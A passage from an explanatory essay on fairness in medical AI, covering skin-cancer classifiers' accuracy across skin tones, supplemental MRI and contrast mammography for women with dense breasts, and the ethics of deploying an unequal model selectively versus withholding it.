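Fine-tuning changed both the labels and the images, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better labels and how much from more varied images. The best clue is the HAM10000 model, which had the widest gap of the three models even though biopsies had confirmed every cancer in its original training set. Better labels can hardly explain why fine-tuning closed that gap. The new images, however, added dark skin, rare diseases and ordinary photographs to training data that had contained only magnified images.

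Labels also affect accuracy. *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* compared networks trained on 804 images of moles and melanomas, using either dermatologists' labels or biopsy results. When checked against biopsies of new images, the networks trained on biopsy labels were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those trained on dermatologists' labels.

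Dermatologists' labels are probably less reliable for dark skin, though that experiment did not compare skin tones. In the Stanford photographs, the three dermatologists, by majority vote, caught 93% of common cancers on light skin and 62% on dark skin. A model trained on such votes would learn to classify many cancers on dark skin as benign. Fine-tuning on the same photographs with the dermatologists' votes as labels could have isolated the effect of the labels, but Daneshjou and colleagues report no such test.

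*DDI-CoCo* (2024) reports that models also did better when the lesion's colour stood out from the surrounding skin, and that fine-tuning on diverse images narrowed both this gap and the one between skin tones. The errors on low-contrast lesions were therefore partly due to a lack of training examples, though a developer might have blamed the images alone. Such shortages are still common. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, found that accuracy still tended to be higher for lighter skin.

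### Extra scans for women with dense breasts

More training images can't help a model find a tumour that the mammogram doesn't show. According to *Cost-effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI and contrast-enhanced mammography*, mammography detects 85.7% of cancers in women with almost entirely fatty breasts but only 61% in women with extremely dense breasts. These women make up about 8% of those screened and have about twice the average risk of breast cancer.

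The Dutch DENSE trial tested whether MRI could find cancers that mammography misses. It enrolled 40,373 women with extremely dense breasts and a clear mammogram, and offered 8,061 of them an MRI. The first round found 16.5 extra cancers per 1,000 scans, according to *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening*.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening appointments. There were 2.5 per 1,000 women in the invited group and 5.0 in the other. After adjustment for women who declined the scan, the rates were 0.8 with MRI and 5.1 without. This drop of 4.3 per 1,000 is better evidence of a benefit than the number of cancers found, because it reflects women who would otherwise have gone home with a clear result and an undetected tumour. But it accounts for only about a quarter of the 16.5 extra cancers. A later mammogram might have caught many of the rest, and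 some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis.

The British BRAID trial compared three extra scans in women aged 50 to 70 with dense breasts and a clear mammogram: abbreviated MRI (a shortened version of the usual MRI scan), contrast-enhanced mammography (an X-ray taken after an injection of dye), and automated ultrasound. The detection rates in the table come from HealthDay's *MRI, mammography outperform whole breast ultrasound for dense breasts*, and the recall rates come from Medicine Today's *Additional contrast-based imaging may lead to earlier cancer detection*. The last two rows are calculated from these rates.

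| Per 1,000 scans | Abbreviated MRI | Contrast-enhanced mammography | Automated ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cancers found | 17.4 | 19.2 | 4.2 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 97 | 97 | 40 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | about 80 | about 78 | about 36 |
| Scans needed per extra cancer | 57 | 52 | 238 |

*Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* (2025), the trial's report, found that the invasive cancers detected by the two contrast methods were half the size of those detected by ultrasound. Dye leaked into the tissue around the vein in three women who had contrast-enhanced mammography. The trial did not estimate overdiagnosis, and ecancer's *Additional imaging techniques detect early stage cancers missed by mammograms* notes that the additional imaging's effect on deaths and its value for money are also still unknown.

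Queen Mary University of London's *Enhanced UK breast screening could detect an extra 3500 cancers per year* reports the researchers' estimate that detecting those cancers across the country might save 700 more women a year. The survival estimate assumes that screening prevents death in about 20% of the cancers it detects, which may be too high if many of the extra cancers are harmless.

The number of false alarms from an extra scan also varies between programmes. *Patient acceptance and implementation of automated breast ultrasound* describes an earlier study, SomoInsight, in which adding ultrasound found 1.9 more cancers per 1,000 women but raised the recall rate from 15.0% to 28.5%. That is about 70 extra recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with about 10 for ultrasound in BRAID. For MRI, *Dense breasts and women's health* cites an analysis in which recalls rose from 3% to 9.5%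 and biopsies from 3% to 6%.

Extra scans can raise detection in one group without lowering it in another because each scan adds information only about the woman who has it. Women with fatty breasts still get the same mammogram, read by the same radiologist or model. The earlier calculation with a second measurement showed the same effect. The hospital doesn't have to sort women by age or race, since the mammogram shows who has dense breasts.

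The trials also suggest that the original gap was larger than it looked. According to Queen Mary University of London, mammograms find about 8 cancers per 1,000 women with dense breasts. The two contrast methods found another 17 to 19 per 1,000 in women whose mammograms were clear. On those numbers, mammography would have caught only about 30% of the cancers present, not 61%. The two percentages cover somewhat different women, and the 30% figure includes tumours that might never have caused symptoms. Even so, an auditor who tests a model against ordinary screening records will probably overestimate how well it works in dense breasts, because those records leave out undetected cancers.

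### Who should get an unequal model

Better data may take years to collect. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) compare three interim options for a model that works well only for some groups: delaying it for everyone, releasing it to everyone, or releasing it only to the groups it serves well. They call the last option selective deployment and defend it with two cases.

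The first is a program from the University of Cambridge that predicts how women with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. Its developers used data from almost a million women and no men, because men account for only about one in 100 cases and the disease behaves differently in them. Vandersluis and Savulescu approve of releasing it for women only. Waiting for enough data on men would have deprived many women of its benefits, while unreliable predictions could have led men to choose the wrong treatment.

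Skin cancer is the harder case, because people with dark skin have suffered injustice in medicine and elsewhere. In 2021, Google released its skin app DermAssist in Europe for people of all skin tones. Of the 16,530 samples used to train the underlying model, 46 showed the darkest skin type. Google said it had gathered more data before the launch, but nobody has published figures on how the app performed in use.

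Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore argue that Google's decision should depend on whether the app does more good than harm for people with dark skin. It might do more good if its errors on dark skin were mostly false alarms that sent people to a specialist. Google should then offer it to everyone and state its error rates for each group. If it did more harm, Google should offer it only to people with light skin while urgently collecting the missing images.

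They accept that past injustice may have caused part of the shortage, and that it gives patients with dark skin a stronger claim. But they hold the priority view, so they weigh that claim against the benefit to patients with light skin, who get melanoma about 30 times as often. They would address the claim in other ways, such as easier and cheaper access to a doctor, better training for doctors, and a firm plan to include the group later. Developers would also have to disclose whom they left out and why.

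Abdulrahman and Trengove, who work at the same company as Vandersluis, reply that selective deployment obviously reduces fairness. They would rather use the model for everyone and lower the threshold for the worse-served group, as is done in bowel-cancer screening. This works only if the model can distinguish ill patients from healthy ones in that group. The original DeepDerm had an AUROC of 0.50 on dark skin, no better than chance, so a lower threshold would have raised the share of healthy people flagged about as much as the share of ill people. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC to 0.74, which could have made a lower threshold a useful alternative to selective deployment.

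Another concern is how developers define the groups. *Generalization* distinguishes exclusion on biological grounds from exclusion by social categories, and the latter could carry past marginalisation into new technology. Skin colour falls under both, because pigment changes what a camera records and the shortage of photographs has partly social causes.

The most direct defence of levelling down comes from a debate about COVID-19. Savulescu and Cameron had supported locking down only the elderly. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) replies that restricting everyone can express a commitment to people's equal moral worth, and that this commitment can outweigh some gains in well-being. But the argument relies on the claim that some interests in moving freely are not fundamental. Having a melanoma caught in time is a fundamental interest, so the argument is much weaker for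 diagnosis.

### Whether withholding the model levels down

Suppose clinicians at a hospital read all the images for groups A and B, and the hospital is considering letting a model read them instead. Each group has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have cancer. The clinicians find 800 cancers in A and 700 in B. The model would find 900 in A and either 750 or 650 in B. In the last row, clinicians also read every image from B that the model doesn't flag, and catch 40% of the cancers the model missed.

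| Who gets the model | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B if the model finds 750 | Cancers found in B if the model finds 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Group A only | 900 | 700 | 700 |
| Everyone | 900 | 750 | 650 |
| Everyone, with extra review for B | 900 | 850 | 790 |

If the model alone finds 750 cancers in B, it performs worse in B than in A but still better than the clinicians do in B. Withholding it from everyone levels down, because it means 100 more missed cancers in A and 50 more in B, the group the decision is supposed to protect. The groups would still be unequal, because the clinicians' performance also differs between them. Restricting the model to A would deprive B of a benefit for no good reason.

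If the model finds only 650 of the cancers in group B, releasing it to everyone without extra review makes B worse off than it is now. Using the model only for A would protect B just as well as withholding it from everyone. Withholding it would therefore be levelling down again, because 100 more cancers would be missed in A with no added benefit to B.

This changes if the hospital can't keep the model away from the patients it would harm. Vandersluis and Savulescu point out that such patients may not fall into neat groups, and that software for detecting unfamiliar images or uncertain predictions is often unreliable. They favour delaying the model in that situation. If extra review isn't possible either, the hospital has to choose between finding 100 cancers in A and finding 50 in B. The priority view would support withholding the model if a cancer found in B counted more than twice as much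 as one found in A.

A patient whose cancer a new model would have caught suffers much the same harm from its being withheld as a patient who loses an existing service. A hospital that withholds the model only for the sake of equality has to justify that harm, even though group A keeps its current care and a no-harm rule with current care as its baseline would allow the decision. If the hospital instead doubts whether the model helps anyone, waiting for proof isn't levelling down. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that DermAssist's benefit to people with light skin is assumed rather than proven.

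The best argument for withholding is that selective deployment could give companies a bad incentive. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that a company could sell a cheaper version for the majority and make only vague promises to everyone else. They want regulators to check that there is a scientific reason for leaving a group out and that the developer includes the group on schedule. A regulator could also let the permission expire. This pressure makes more sense for a company of Google's size than for a university team, and it won't help if the disease is so rare in a group that the data can't be collected. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that some very small groups may always have to rely on human care.

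Giving some patient groups a later, better-tested version could raise or lower their trust. Vandersluis and Savulescu suggest that these groups may find this reassuring, particularly if they distrust medical research. But the same patients may feel that they are once again last in line. A hospital could ask them before it decides.

In the table, extra review finds the most cancers in B however the model performs, but that depends on how good the reviewers are. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Help from an AI system raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but it widened the gap between skin tones for the primary-care physicians.

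Fine-tuning a model can change the best division of labour between it and doctors. In the Stanford results, dermatologists had an AUROC of 0.62 on dark skin, better than the original models but worse than the fine-tuned ones. Letting them overrule the model from a photograph alone would probably have helped patients before fine-tuning and harmed them afterwards. Examining the patient in person or taking a biopsy would still add information that the photograph lacks.

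Google appears to send questionable DermAssist images to a human specialist. Vandersluis and Savulescu see this as a promising way to serve under-represented groups while also producing the training images those groups lack. But they warn that it may not scale, and they say patients should know when a person rather than the software is making the diagnosis.

### When staff and scanners are scarce

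In the example, clinicians now read 20,000 images. If the model read all of group A's images and clinicians read only the group B images it didn't flag, they would read fewer than 10,000. Using the model in A would free more than enough time for the extra review in B, which withholding it would not do. But if the hospital used the time saved to cut staff, or was already short of people to read images, the review would compete with other patients' care for clinicians' time.

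Extra breast scans raise the same problem. *Is molecular breast imaging suitable for use in UK breast cancer pathways?* concludes that the UK could not widely adopt another method of extra imaging without first solving staff shortages and other constraints. It also cites a study in which handheld ultrasound was not cost-effective in the UK. In BRAID, about 97 of every 1,000 contrast scans led to a recall, so a programme needs staff for the follow-up tests as well as for the scans.

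Suppose a hospital's MRI scanner is fully booked, and 1,000 scans for women with dense breasts would find 17 cancers. If the slots have to come from other patients, whose scans would have found 12 cancers, those patients would be worse off. Refusing the women's scans might then be justified to protect the other patients. Refusing the scans because women with fatty breasts would not get them too would be levelling down. A new scanner would remove the conflict over slots, but the health service would have to raise the money or take it from something else.

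A limited number of scans can find more cancers if each woman is scanned less often. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends MRI for women with extremely dense breasts at least every four years, and preferably every two or three. In the DENSE trial, the yield fell from 16.5 extra cancers per 1,000 scans in the first round to 5.8 in the second, two years later. A programme with 1,000 scans per round would therefore find about 22 extra cancers over two rounds if it scanned the same women twice, and about 33 if it scanned different women each time, assuming the second group has the same yield as the first. Scanning different women would also reach twice as many, but each would wait four years for her next scan, and a fast-growing tumour could appear in between.
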